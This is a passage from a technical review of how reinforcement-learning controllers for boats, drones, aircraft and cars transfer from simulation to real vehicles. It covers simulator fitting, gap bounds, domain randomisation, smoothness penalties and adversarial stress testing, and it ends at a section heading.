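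$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{c} k_c \left\lVert x_c^{\text{sim}}(\theta) - x_c^{\text{real}} \right\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of parameters, each $c$ is a recorded quantity such as speed or turning rate, and the weights $k_c$ put these quantities on a similar scale. Ilie and colleagues cut the recordings into 1.5 s windows and simulated each window from its measured starting state, so errors couldn't build up over a whole drive. They then compared simulated and measured paths on recordings that the search had not used.

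Teams can also fit one effect at a time. For example, *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Maneuver Control of a Variable-Pitch MAV* (2025) uses thrust commands and recorded accelerations to estimate a single drag coefficient for a small aircraft with adjustable propeller blades.

The manoeuvres have to excite each motion separately, and the instruments have to measure it well. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* reports aerodynamic coefficients from three flights. The first used the autopilot's estimate of angle of attack, and the autopilot mostly kept the aircraft stable, which mixed rolling with yawing. The other two measured angle of attack with a wind vane and flew without stabilisation. The first flight gave less than half as much lift per degree of angle of attack as the other two, which agreed within 9%.

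Even on the third flight, one of the better ones, the model accounted for 80% of the variation in lift and 69% in pitching moment, but only 25% in rolling moment and 11% in side force. The estimated effect of the rudder on side force changed sign between the second and third flights. When the team used the model from the third flight to predict the second, its predictions followed the trends but had sizeable errors. The team accepted the model because they planned to vary its parameters during training, a method called domain randomisation.

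Once the replay is good enough, the policy should control both the simulator and the vehicle from the same starting states. Real starting states are hard to repeat. Ilie and colleagues started each skid by replaying one recorded set of commands from the same position. In the medium-difficulty skid, the car's sideslip (the angle between where it points and where it travels) was still between 13° and 24° in the middle half of the runs. A team therefore needs to repeat each test and compare the spread of results as well as the averages.

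Some statistical methods use matched pairs of simulated and real trials. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) notes that requiring such pairs constrains robot testing, and that they may be impossible to obtain. One of these methods, SureSim, works best with a simulator whose error stays constant from trial to trial, even if the error is large, because a constant error is easy to correct.

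On the real car, the policy recovered in all 30 runs of the easy skid, 28 of 29 runs of the medium skid and 15 of 30 runs of the hard skid. These results show that the policy transferred, but not how accurate the fitted simulator was. The simulated recovery rates in the paper come from other parameters and starting states. A direct comparison would need simulated runs of the same three skids with the fitted parameters.

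Teams should compare several quantities, because a simulator can match some and miss others. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) found that their simulator matched a real car's heading change and sideslip in a spinning turn but not its sideways force or roll. The measurements also go out of date as the vehicle changes. Batista and colleagues had to repeat their thruster identification after replacing broken propellers, and Ilie and colleagues note that battery charge and tyre wear change how their car responds.

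### Why a good replay can still mislead

Replaying recorded commands in the simulator is an open-loop test, because the commands don't respond to what the simulator does. A human driver's commands often change slowly, which can hide a delay missing from the simulator. If the driver weaves once every ten seconds, omitting a 100 ms delay makes the simulated steering differ from the real steering by at most 6% of its amplitude. In a loop that corrects once a second, the difference reaches 62%. An engineer who saw only the slow replay could reasonably call the match good, even though the delay would make the policy weave on the real vehicle.

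The recorded commands should cover the frequencies that the policy will use. Bøhn and colleagues added an oscillation to their drone's control surfaces for 15 seconds, sweeping from 8 to 12 Hz, the range in which they expected its main motions. Their model came mostly from wind-tunnel tests, yet its predictions differed significantly from the flight data, particularly for the pitching moment.

The policy may also enter situations that the recorded manoeuvres did not cover, where the simulator's fitted parameters are least reliable. It learns whatever earns reward in the simulator, including behaviour that depends on the simulator's errors. For example, the boat policy that missed a turn on the river was trained in a simulator fitted to a single zigzag manoeuvre.

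Short windows also hide slow errors, because restarting the simulation from the measured state every 1.5 s removes any bias that takes longer to build up. In flight, Bøhn and colleagues' policy consistently settled to one side of its target roll and pitch, and several changes to its design and training failed to remove this error. No such consistent offset appeared in the simulator, so only the closed-loop comparison revealed it.

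A simulator can have a large replay error and still match the vehicle well in closed loop. For example, a simulated car with slightly wrong drag drifts far from the recorded path in a long replay, but a policy that holds its speed by feedback easily corrects for the difference. A large replay error is therefore a reason to investigate, using the closed-loop comparison to determine whether the error matters.

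### Bounding the gap with a function

Replay tests give the gap at the states that a team happened to visit. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, try to bound it over a whole range of states. They compare two descriptions of a system. One is a simple mathematical model $f$, which predicts the next state from the present state $x$ and command $u$. The other is a detailed simulator $\hat f$, whose next state also depends on random noise $w$. The stochastic simulation-gap function $\gamma$ limits how far the simulator's average next state lies from the model's prediction:

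$$\left| \mathbb{E}_w\!\left[\hat f_i(x,u,w)\right] - f_i(x,u) \right| \le \gamma_i(x,u)$$

The index $i$ runs over the state variables, such as position and heading. The bound covers one time step and depends on the state and command, so it can be tight during gentle motion and loose elsewhere.

To compute it, Sangeerth and colleagues choose sample states spaced so that every possible state lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of one of them. For each sample state and each allowed command, they run the model once and the simulator $n$ times, for one step each, and average the simulator's results. An optimiser then finds the lowest function $g_i$ of a chosen form that stays above every measured difference by a margin $\delta_{1,i}$. The final bound adds two more allowances:

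$$\gamma_i(x,u) = g_i(x,u) + L_i\,\epsilon + \delta_{2,i}$$

The term $L_i\,\epsilon$ covers states between the samples, where $L_i$ limits how quickly the quantities can change from one state to the next. The margins $\delta_{1,i}$ and $\delta_{2,i}$ allow for estimating an average from a finite number of runs. If $V_i$ is an upper limit on the variance of the simulator's output, the paper gives the bound a confidence of at least

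$$1 - \sum_i \left( \frac{V_i}{\delta_{1,i}^2\, n} + \frac{2V_i}{\delta_{2,i}^2\, n} \right)$$

More runs raise the confidence, and smaller margins lower it.

To extend the guarantee to the controller, the designer treats the gap as a disturbance that can push each predicted state up or down by as much as $\gamma_i$, and designs the controller to meet the requirement for any disturbance within that range. If the bound holds, the simulator's average trajectory should meet the requirement too. In tests on a simulated TurtleBot, a wheeled robot, a controller from an earlier method that ignored randomness hit obstacles in 44 of 1,000 runs, while the new controller hit none. Sangeerth and colleagues state a guarantee of 95.95% for the robot and 93.8% for a simulated pendulum.

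The method assumes smooth behaviour, a finite list of commands and a known limit on the variance. In the examples, Sangeerth and colleagues estimated the variance and the smoothness from data, so the guarantee depends on those estimates. The smoothness assumption is also doubtful during sudden events, such as a wheel striking a kerb.

The guarantee covers the average trajectory and doesn't limit collisions in individual runs, some of which can hit an obstacle that the average clears. The proof also bounds the chance of error for only one state and command at a time, but a controller needs the bound to hold at every state it visits. The controllers in the examples are conventional and were designed to account for the gap between simulator and vehicle. To use the result for an existing neural policy, a team would have to prove separately that the policy tolerates the same disturbance.

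Some of the printed numbers for the robot also need checking. With the paper's variance limits, the confidence formula gives about 57%, not the stated 95.95%. The bound on the position disturbance is about 11 cm per step, but the robot's top speed is 1 m/s, so it can move only 1 cm in a 0.01 s step, and no controller could guarantee to counter a disturbance that large. The 1,000 runs without a failure are therefore better evidence for this controller than the stated percentage.

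The paper measures the gap between a mathematical model and a simulator, and assumes that the simulator is close to reality. For vehicle assurance, its most important limit is that it compares neither with a real vehicle. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025) presents a related method that also compares a mathematical model with a simulator. Both papers leave real-world measurements to future work.

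Running the method on a vehicle instead of the simulator would take a very large number of trials. Covering the robot's three state variables at the stated spacing takes at least 4.8 million states, and the method tries each of 441 commands 1,000 times in every state, which comes to more than two trillion trials. Halving the spacing would multiply the number of states by eight, or by about 4,000 for a rigid aircraft model, which has twelve state variables.

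### Judging whether a simulation is credible

Whether to trust a simulation depends on the measured gap between simulator and vehicle, which decision the simulation supports, and how much harm a wrong answer could do. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) provides a framework for this judgement, called a credibility assessment. According to an earlier revision, the aims are for people who make decisions affecting safety or mission success to be able to judge how credible the results are, and to see when someone has used a simulation outside its limits of operation.

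The current version has 43 requirements and a rating scale from 0 to 4, according to *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, a summary by the vendor Validas. Level 0 means insufficient evidence. Level 4 for validation means that all of the model's outputs compare well with data from the real system across its full operation. Teams report ratings for both the model's capability and the particular results, according to *Trustworthiness in Simulation*, by another vendor, ESRD. According to a NASA software handbook, the standard does not cover models embedded in control software, such as one that an on-board safety filter might use to predict the vehicle's motion. NASA's software rules cover those models.

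An assessor should begin with the simulator's stated use, because a simulation is valid only for particular purposes. A simulator that correctly ranks two policies may still be too inaccurate to estimate a collision rate. NASA's draft handbook (2026) for applying the current standard adds an appendix on use statements. For Ilie and colleagues' car, such a statement might limit the simulator to predicting recovery from skids at 3 to 4 m/s, with plastic tyre covers on a smooth epoxy floor. The measurements would not support using it for rubber tyres on wet asphalt.

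The assessor also needs to know how uncertain the results are. In the interception study, the estimated effect of the elevator on pitch was 25% larger on one flight than on the next. Running the policy with both values and some in between would show how much the results depend on the estimate. If the policy meets its requirement with one value and fails with the other, the team needs better flight data before it can claim a pass.

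The limits of the validated region matter most for learned controllers, because training explores widely and a simulator gives precise-looking results even where no data supports them. In the interception study, the identification flights reached an angle of attack of about 25°, so the team chose that as the limit. Their simulator used a penalty to discourage high angles, but ended a run only at 60°. In the one simulated engagement that they plot in detail, the aircraft stayed within 10°. A team could log every step outside the validated region across all its test runs, and exclude any run with such a step from the evidence for a pass.

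## Training a policy to survive the move from simulation

Once a team has measured how its simulator differs from the vehicle, it can correct the simulator, train a policy that tolerates the difference, or train the policy further on the vehicle itself. In a zero-shot transfer, a policy trained in simulation runs on the real vehicle without further training. Zero-shot trials on boats, aircraft and a van suggest that training for tolerance works well against differences the simulator can represent, such as a heavier load or a weaker thruster. It helps much less when the simulator omits an effect, and in several trials the missing effect was in the actuators.

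### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation varies the simulator's physical parameters during training, so that the policy can't rely on any one set of values. Let $\xi$ stand for the parameters, such as mass, drag and wind, and $p(\xi)$ for the distribution from which the simulator draws them. Training then maximises

$$J_{\text{DR}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t \;\middle|\; \pi, \xi \right] \right]$$

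The inner expectation is the ordinary training objective for one version of the vehicle, and the outer one averages it over all the versions.

For their tailless drone, Bøhn and colleagues drew new parameters at the start of every 18-second training episode. They drew each parameter from a range based on how uncertain its estimate was. Parameters for effects that depend on rotation rate got wider ranges, because their estimates came from airflow simulations and not from the wind tunnel. Each episode also had a steady wind of up to 15 m/s from a random direction.

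Averaging reward across simulated versions of the vehicle can hide failures on some of them. If one version in twenty has a badly weakened thruster, a policy that fails on that version but does slightly better on the other nineteen may have a higher average reward than a policy that copes with all twenty. A team should therefore report results separately for different parameter values, especially near the edges of the range. It should also check that the combinations of values are physically plausible. A simulator that draws mass and rotational inertia independently, for example, can create vehicles that nobody could build, and the policy may give up performance to handle them.

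Training on a wide range of simulated conditions has a drawback even when all of them are realistic, because a policy that can't tell whether the vehicle is light or heavy has to use one response for both. Chang, Vivekanadan and colleagues studied this tradeoff in *Learning to Dock* (2025), using a simulated eight-thruster underwater vehicle that had to enter a box 0.7 m across. They trained one policy without payloads, one with random payloads of up to 2.5 kg, and one with payloads of up to 5 kg placed further from the vehicle's centre. A fourth policy trained on the widest range and also received its last three observations. They trained each type three times and tested it in 20 episodes at each of three payloads: none, 3.5 kg and 7 kg. The 7 kg payload was heavier than any used in training.

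With no payload or 3.5 kg, all four types of policy brought the vehicle about equally close to its target. With 7 kg, the policy trained on the wide range had the smallest position error. At every load, however, its orientation was slightly less accurate than that of the policy trained without payloads. The policy trained on the narrow range had the least accurate orientation, so accuracy did not simply fall as the range grew. Adding history to the wide-range policy removed its extra orientation error, but it also removed the advantage in position at 7 kg.

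Chang and colleagues conclude that a team might start real tests with the plain policy and add randomisation or memory cautiously as problems arise. That advice may not hold on real water, because they tested only in a simulator whose thrusters respond instantly. The study therefore leaves out the kind of actuator fault that caused the most trouble on a real boat.

### Actuator limits, delay and noise

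In 2025, Batista and colleagues trained a policy for their waste-collecting catamaran in a widely randomised simulation. On the water, they compared it with model predictive control, a conventional method that repeatedly plans the next few seconds using a model of the boat. They tested both controllers on the ordinary boat, and then with a 4 kg weight on its right side and a net of bottles dragging behind.

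The load increased the time per metre by about 14% for the policy and 15% for the conventional controller. With the load, the policy's path was on average 0.16 m longer than a straight line, compared with 0.78 m for the conventional controller. Thruster effort rose by 27% for the policy and 9% for the conventional controller, but the two ended up nearly equal because the policy had used less effort without the load. In turns on the spot, the policy overshot, while the conventional controller turned more slowly or reversed into position.

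The failure occurred because the simulator did not model the thruster's rate limit. The policy had trained with thrust varying by up to 50%, but varying the strength of the thrust, however widely, does not prepare a policy for a thruster that takes two seconds to reverse.

Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, put the measured limit into the simulator and narrowed the other ranges:

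| Varied in training | 2025 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Thruster force | up to 50% | up to 10% |
| Centre of mass | up to 10 cm | up to 5 cm |
| Outside forces | ±2.5 N | ±0.3 N |
| Outside turning moment | ±1.0 N m | ±0.3 N m |
| Water drag | ±10%, and ±100% for one rotational term | fixed at measured values |
| Limit on thruster rate | missing | included |

They also trained a second policy that was identical except that it had no rate limit, which isolates the limit's effect. The boat then attempted to reach 15 targets, 3 to 9 m away, in each of 14 conditions. Each of the 210 real trials had a matching trial in a second simulator, whose physics code was independent of the training simulator's. An attempt succeeded if the boat passed within 15 cm of the target on its first approach. The target positions came from a simulated camera, so errors in real images could not affect the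 comparison.

In ordinary conditions, the policy trained with the rate limit reached all 15 targets and turned an average of 10° more than it needed to. The policy trained without the limit reached 11, used about twice the thruster effort, and turned an average of 123° more than it needed to. In the second simulator, it reached 14 of 15 targets but made the same unnecessary turns, so a team that looked only at success rates there could have missed the problem.

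Across the other conditions, the policy trained with the rate limit reached 179 of 180 targets, missing one when the right thruster was at half strength. In the hardest condition, with an off-centre load, extra drag, a thruster weakened by 30% and noisy target positions, the boat reached every target but used two thirds more effort than normal. It could therefore meet a requirement based only on reaching targets despite this loss of endurance.

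These results rest on 15 trials per condition, so a boat with a true miss rate of one target in ten would still have a perfect score about a fifth of the time. Batista and colleagues define the gap between simulator and boat as the average difference between matched trials, but the values they tabulate equal the differences between the simulator's average and the boat's average. Errors in opposite directions cancel in those values, so individual trials may have differed by more than the table shows.

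The team also ran five field trials with the real camera and 40 floating bottles. The boat collected 35 on its own and needed manual help with the other five, which had drifted out of the search area. The weakness in these trials was the conventional software that chose the next target, which kept no record of bottles that left the camera's view.

Training should include delay as well as the rate limit, but the importance of delay depends on the vehicle. Adding 100 ms of delay to the position estimate barely affected the boat policy trained with the rate limit, because the boat turns slowly. The drone responds much faster and needed a 100 ms delay in training to stop its pitching, although Bøhn and colleagues estimated the real delay at about 10 ms. Training with too long a delay, however, teaches the policy to correct more gently than the vehicle requires.

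For sensor noise, Bøhn and colleagues first estimated the noise of their hardware and then simulated errors that drift, using what mathematicians call an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. In its simplest form,

$$w_{t+1} = (1 - \theta\,\Delta t)\, w_t + \sigma \sqrt{\Delta t}\; z_t$$

where $w_t$ is the error in a reading, $\Delta t$ is the time between readings and $z_t$ is fresh random noise. A small $\theta$ makes each error persist for longer, and $\sigma$ sets its size. If the errors were independent from one reading to the next, the policy could average them away, which it can't do with a sensor that drifts.

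### Penalties on jerky commands

Rapidly switching a motor up and down wastes power, heats the motor and wears out the gears on a real vehicle, but it has no such effects in many simulators. Neuroflight, an early framework for training racing drones to control their own motors, is a severe example of the problem this causes. *How to Train your Quadrotor* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) reports that only one of the dozens of policies Neuroflight trained in simulation was controllable on the real drone. Even that policy drew 22.87 A in flight, compared with 8.07 A for a tuned conventional controller, and its motor commands oscillated at about 330 Hz.

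Neuroflight did penalise changes in the motor commands. But it added five reward terms together, with weights of up to a billion, so a policy could make up for rough commands by gaining elsewhere. Mysore and colleagues replaced the sum with a geometric mean:

$$r = \left(r_{\text{track}} \; r_{\text{thrust}} \; r_{\text{smooth}}\right)^{1/3}$$

The reward is the geometric mean of three terms, each between 0 and 1. The first measures how well the drone follows the pilot's commands, the second how close the motors stay to their hovering output, and the third how little the motor commands change. A score near zero on any term brings the reward close to zero. A policy that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 would get 0.43, compared with 0.63 from an ordinary average.

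The new policies drew 5.86 A on average and oscillated at about 130 Hz, with smaller amplitudes. They also followed the pilot slightly better than the Neuroflight policy, with an average error of 4.2°/s instead of 5.2°/s. Besides changing the reward, Mysore and colleagues gave the policy its own previous command as an input and trained it on continuously changing targets instead of sudden steps, so we can't tell from the flights how much the reward contributed. They also stopped training after about a million steps, because policies that trained for longer did better in simulation but often flew worse. Simulated scores are therefore a poor way to choose between policies that all do well in simulation.

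For their flights in 2021, Bøhn and colleagues put smoothness penalties into the training objective and left them out of the reward. In effect, training maximises

$$J(\pi) - \lambda_T \left\lVert \pi(s_t) - \pi(s_{t+1}) \right\rVert - \lambda_S \left\lVert \pi(s_t) - \pi(\hat s_t) \right\rVert$$

where $s_t$ is what the policy senses at step $t$ and $\hat s_t$ is the same input with a little random noise added. The first penalty discourages sudden changes from one step to the next. The second discourages different commands for nearly identical measurements. A third, smaller penalty pulls the control surfaces towards their positions in level flight.

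The policy flew the drone, a Skywalker X8, on two days in September 2021 at an airfield in Norway. The first day was calm, and on the second the wind averaged 12.5 m/s, 70% of the drone's cruising speed. The policy followed targets from a pilot, from the autopilot's route guidance and from a fixed series of steps. The pilot could take back control at any moment with a switch, and the policy did not perform take-offs or landings.

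The policy's responses were comparable to those of ArduPlane, a widely used conventional autopilot. Its commands were 2% rougher in roll and 44% rougher in pitch, though gusts may explain some of that. The aircraft also differed between the two sets of manoeuvres, because it was damaged after the ArduPlane runs and the policy flew it with a new wing and duct tape. That is some evidence of robustness, but two days with one aircraft isn't enough to tell how often the policy would lose control.

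Smoothness penalties can make a policy too gentle, so that it responds sluggishly or leaves small errors uncorrected. The penalties may have contributed to the X8's steady offset in flight, although Bøhn and colleagues suspect that the policy was overfitted to the simulator. They removed the offset without changing the policy, by measuring it and shifting the targets by the same amount.

### Policies that infer the dynamics from recent history

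A policy that receives only the latest measurements can't detect whether its vehicle is loaded, damaged or drifting in a current. If it also receives recent measurements and commands, it can compare its commands with their effects. The X8 policy received its last ten measurements, covering 0.2 seconds. This history is useful in combination with domain randomisation, because training doesn't reward a policy for recognising changes if the simulated vehicle never changes.

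Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Sea*, applied this to a 17-ton vessel. Once a second, their policy chooses one of 18 headings, spaced 20° apart. A conventional inner loop turns that heading and a fixed speed of 10 knots into throttle and rudder commands, so the policy does not have to learn how the engines respond. In training, the water moved with a velocity of

$$v_{\text{current}} = A\, f(t)\, d_{\text{main}} + \epsilon\, d_{\text{random}}(t)$$

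The simulator drew a new main direction $d_{\text{main}}$ and peak strength $A$ for the current in each run. Within a run, $f(t)$ varied only between 0.8 and 1, and the second term added a small disturbance. Since the current mostly keeps its direction, a policy with memory can infer that direction from the vessel's drift and steer against the current.

Cui and colleagues tested the policy at sea on two layouts, a coastline and a port entrance, and compared it with one policy trained without randomisation and another without history. They plot one track for each policy on each layout. The full policy reached its destination smoothly on both layouts. The policy trained without randomisation oscillated along its path, and the one without history steered erratically and collided.

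The vessel steered around coastlines and fixed obstacles that existed only on the simulator's map. Other vessels were real, and an operator stayed on board to take over if necessary. The software also blocked any heading that it predicted would soon lead to a collision. That prediction ignored the vessel's momentum, which helps explain why the policy without history still collided.

The tracks are good evidence that randomisation and history both matter for a heavy vessel, but they provide very little evidence about reliability. In simulation, the full policy completed 93% of its runs along the coastline and 90% of those into the port. A vessel with exactly those success rates would have an 84% chance of completing one run of each, so two good tracks can't distinguish it from a much safer vessel.

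Giving the policy a history as input also creates a risk when it takes control, because that history first covers a period when a person or another controller was steering. Training may never have included this situation. Tests should include the handover at different speeds and during manoeuvres.

### Matching the policy's inputs and outputs to a road vehicle

Varying parameters doesn't help if the real vehicle can't supply the inputs the policy had in the simulator. Huang and colleagues faced this problem with their Ford van, which had to build an overhead map from one camera. Their software labels the road, vehicles and other objects in each image, then projects the labels onto flat ground.

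The resulting map is poor. In 200 simulated scenes, the area it marked as road overlapped the true road by only 35%, and the overlap for lane markings, vehicles and pedestrians was below 1%. Huang and colleagues therefore trained the policy in two phases, first for a million steps with a perfect map, so that it learned to command curvature and speed, and then for half a million steps with the camera-based map. Training had been unstable when they tried to introduce both changes at once.

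To turn the commands into steering, the van uses the formula

$$\delta = \arctan(L\kappa)$$

where $\delta$ is the angle of the front wheels, $\kappa$ is the curvature and $L$ is the distance between the axles. A conventional controller tracks the speed. Moving the policy to another vehicle then means measuring a few quantities and tuning the speed controller, which took about 30 minutes for the van.

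These changes greatly reduced performance in simulation. The original policy completed 57% of its test routes. It completed 37% with the new commands, and 27% with both the new commands and the camera-based map. The final version ran a red light in 13 of its 30 test runs and collided in nine. In towns that weren't used in training, neither the final version nor the original policy completed more than 10% of routes, so the transfer method didn't cause the poor results there.

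The real trials took place on one day in December 2025, at up to 15 km/h. The van attempted each of three tasks 20 times:

| Task | Successes, main policy | Successes, comparison policy |
|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Passing a fixed obstacle | 16 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Stopping at a stop sign, in some cases with a pedestrian | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The comparison policy used the same transfer method but a simpler reward. The large differences on the last two tasks suggest that a good transfer method can't make up for a poor reward. At the stop sign, the safety driver had to intervene in four of the main policy's 20 trials, which would be unacceptable in ordinary traffic.

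The real success rates are higher than the simulated ones because the real tasks were much easier. They were short and slow, and none included a traffic light, the most common cause of failure in simulation. The results also don't extend to higher speeds. In Huang and colleagues' formula, the limit on how far steering errors can push the van sideways in a given time grows with the square of its speed, so it would be 11 times as large at 50 km/h as at 15 km/h. They fairly describe the trials as a proof of concept.

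Their paper also gives a "transfer guarantee", a lower limit on the total reward that the policy earns on the real vehicle. One term in it is the total variation distance between the inputs in training and those on the road, multiplied by $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in one step. The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event in the two settings. With a typical discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, this term exceeds the whole range of possible total rewards once the distance passes 1%. Real and simulated camera maps almost certainly differ by more than that, so the guarantee gives no useful assurance about the van.

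### Correcting the simulator and training on the vehicle

A team can also use recordings from the vehicle to improve the simulator. Bøhn and colleagues did this by hand when they removed the propeller torque, as did Batista and colleagues when they added the rate limit. When nobody can identify the missing effect, a team can train a second network, $g$, to predict the simulator's error:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t) + g(x_t, u_t)$$

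Here $f$ is the original simulator, $x_t$ is the vehicle's state and $u_t$ is the command. Training adjusts $g$ until the sum matches the recorded motion. The policy then trains in the corrected simulator.

A learned correction to the simulator is reliable only near the recorded data, and the policy may reach states far from that data where the correction's errors earn reward. The simulated score then rises while performance on the vehicle falls. The team has to record the new behaviour, refit the correction and retrain the policy, perhaps several times.

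The correction also needs the right inputs. On the catamaran, the rate limit makes the thrust depend on earlier commands. A correction whose only inputs are the boat's motion and the latest command can't represent that limit, however much data it has. Measuring the motor signal with an oscilloscope was a better solution and gave the team a number other engineers could check.

Fine-tuning continues the policy's training with data from the real vehicle. Safety may be a bigger obstacle than the amount of data needed. The X8 policy needed only about three minutes of simulated flight, after an initial 100 seconds of random commands, and Bøhn and colleagues suggest that such efficiency could eventually allow training entirely in the air. But reinforcement learning involves trying commands whose results aren't yet known, and some of them could be dangerous on an aircraft. Training in the air would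 therefore need a reliable way to limit which commands the policy can try.

Fine-tuning can also make a policy worse in conditions missing from the new data. A boat policy that trains further on calm days may lose some of its ability to handle wind, and trials on more calm days would not reveal the loss, so the team has to repeat the original tests across the whole operating domain. Where possible, adjusting something outside the network is simpler, as Huang and colleagues did by spending ten minutes tuning the van's speed controller. The weights then stay the same, although the team still has to retest the closed loop.

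## Choosing simulation tests that can expose failures

A policy usually does well in tests drawn from the range of conditions it trained on, so a team looking for failures has to choose its tests deliberately. The best choice depends on the team's aim. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how often failures happen. A method that suits one aim can mislead on another. For example, a search that steers other ships towards a vessel may find collisions quickly, but the share of its runs that end in a collision isn't the collision rate at sea.

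### Recorded scenarios and parameter grids

Recorded scenarios are realistic because each one happened. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, proposed measures of how well a set of scenarios covers the operating domain and applied them to more than 200,000 scenarios from HighD, a data set of motorway traffic. Coverage reached 100% under certain conditions, but they left measuring the completeness of the data to future work. Dangerous events are also rare in recordings, as *ScenePilot* (2026) points out. Passing recorded scenarios therefore shows that a policy copes with ordinary traffic but is weak evidence that it can handle emergencies.

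A parameter grid describes a scenario with a few numbers and tests combinations of them, including ones that nobody has recorded. It shows which combinations fail and whether parameters interact, but not what happens between grid points or when a parameter not included in the grid changes.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, use recordings to decide where in the parameter space to test. For a cut-in, where another car moves into the lane ahead, the parameters are the gap and the difference in speed between the two cars. For each combination, they calculate how hard the automated car must brake to avoid a crash. They leave out cases that need almost no response and cases where a crash is unavoidable, then choose the most tests from the hardest of the remaining cases.

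*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, on 14 driving skills in simulation. A single collision meant failing the skill, and Autoware passed six. It avoided every car that cut in, but hit 79% of the pedestrians who crossed the road away from a crosswalk.

Liu and colleagues chose the number of cases so that passing them all would give 95% confidence in the skill. The calculation assumes that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones, and in their cut-in example they set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. Autoware violated this assumption in a separate test, where it got stuck in a roundabout only when another car was in one particular position relative to it. A grid could easily miss that position.

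### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing uses a search algorithm, often reinforcement learning, to make the system under test fail. The algorithm controls disturbances such as gusts, sensor errors or the movements of other vehicles. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, look for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure:

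$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_T} \; \sum_{t=0}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{such that the run ends in failure}$$

Here $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, and $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is its probability density when the simulation is in state $s_t$. Probability matters because almost any vehicle can fail under severe enough disturbances, such as an oncoming car swerving across the road at the last moment.

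Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision, and reported the most likely near-collisions to its developers. They also describe a variant that searches for cases where a new version of a system fails and the old one doesn't, which would be useful after retraining a policy.

In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) show how much random testing can miss. Their network steers a simulated Cessna along a taxiway, using one camera image per second to set the rudder. In 400 runs from random starting positions, the aircraft was always within about a metre of the centreline after 20 seconds. They then ran a search that could slightly alter the brightness of each pixel. The search found no failure with changes of up to 2.7% of the brightness range,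 but at 2.8% it found a sequence of changes that took the aircraft more than 10 m from the centreline.

With changes of 3.5%, the search forced the aircraft off the taxiway by turning it right and then sharply left, since pushing it steadily to one side was not enough. Random changes of the same size never moved it more than 5 m from the centreline, even when Julian and colleagues chose the most disruptive of 5,000 at each step. They traced the failure to the gaps between the painted dashes of the centreline. When they repeated the attack from other starting points, only the paths that crossed the centreline in a gap reached the taxiway's edge. Developers can use such a finding, for example by adding more images taken between dashes to the training data.

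However, a failure is only "most likely" under the assumed probabilities. Julian and colleagues assumed normally distributed pixel changes, which may not resemble a skid mark or a puddle. The search can also miss more likely failures. With changes of up to 3.5%, a search with six options at each step found a much less likely failure than a search with two, even though the six options included those two. A search that finds no failures generally doesn't prove that the system is safe.

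Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the method also tends to find unavoidable failures and to repeat the same type. They found a wider variety by building knowledge of driving into the search's reward. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) raises the related problem that a single failure rate combines crashes the car could have prevented with crashes it couldn't. *ScenePilot* therefore targets situations that are physically solvable, but only just.

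The same caution applies to the ship tests by Sitorus and colleagues. A learned search policy steered two ships to cause a collision with a third, whose collision-avoidance system could respond to only one threat at a time. The policy could add up to five waypoints to each ship's route, and its reward discouraged abrupt turns. Over five training runs, it caused collisions in an average of 67 of 100 traffic cases.

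That figure measures how well the search can cause collisions when the system under test is deliberately simple. The search's penalty on abrupt turns makes the ships' tracks more plausible, but it does not measure how likely real ships are to follow them. Because the designers knew the system's weakness in advance, the experiment is a useful check on the search itself. A team should confirm that its search can find a known fault before it is reassured by a search that finds none.

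### Accelerated testing with adversarial traffic

Simulating ordinary traffic until the policy crashes takes too long, because most simulated miles are uneventful. Liu and colleagues speed this up by making dangerous behaviour more common. At each moment, their software estimates how likely each nearby vehicle is to make each possible move, and how likely that move is to cause a crash. It then makes the most threatening vehicle choose dangerous moves more often, while the others drive normally. To estimate how often the policy would crash in ordinary traffic, it weights each run to correct for the added dangerous moves.

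Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated test site in this traffic. Its estimated crash rate was one per 330 miles, compared with about one per 330,000 miles for human drivers in Michigan. The laps also exposed faults the team had not been looking for, such as getting stuck in the roundabout, a problem Autoware's developers then fixed. Autoware also stopped on a green light for a car facing a red one, because its predictions ignored traffic lights.

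The crash rate depends on how the simulated drivers behave. Liu and colleagues have these drivers occasionally overlook a nearby vehicle, and tune these errors until the simulated crashes match Michigan's statistics. They therefore assume that people make the same errors around an automated car as they do around each other. The tests also gave Autoware the true positions of other road users, so its crash rate with real sensors could be higher.

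The method estimates which moves are dangerous using a model of human driving in place of the car under test. It therefore doesn't make situations more common when a person would handle them easily but the policy handles them badly, and it may need many more laps to find them.

### The J-turn study

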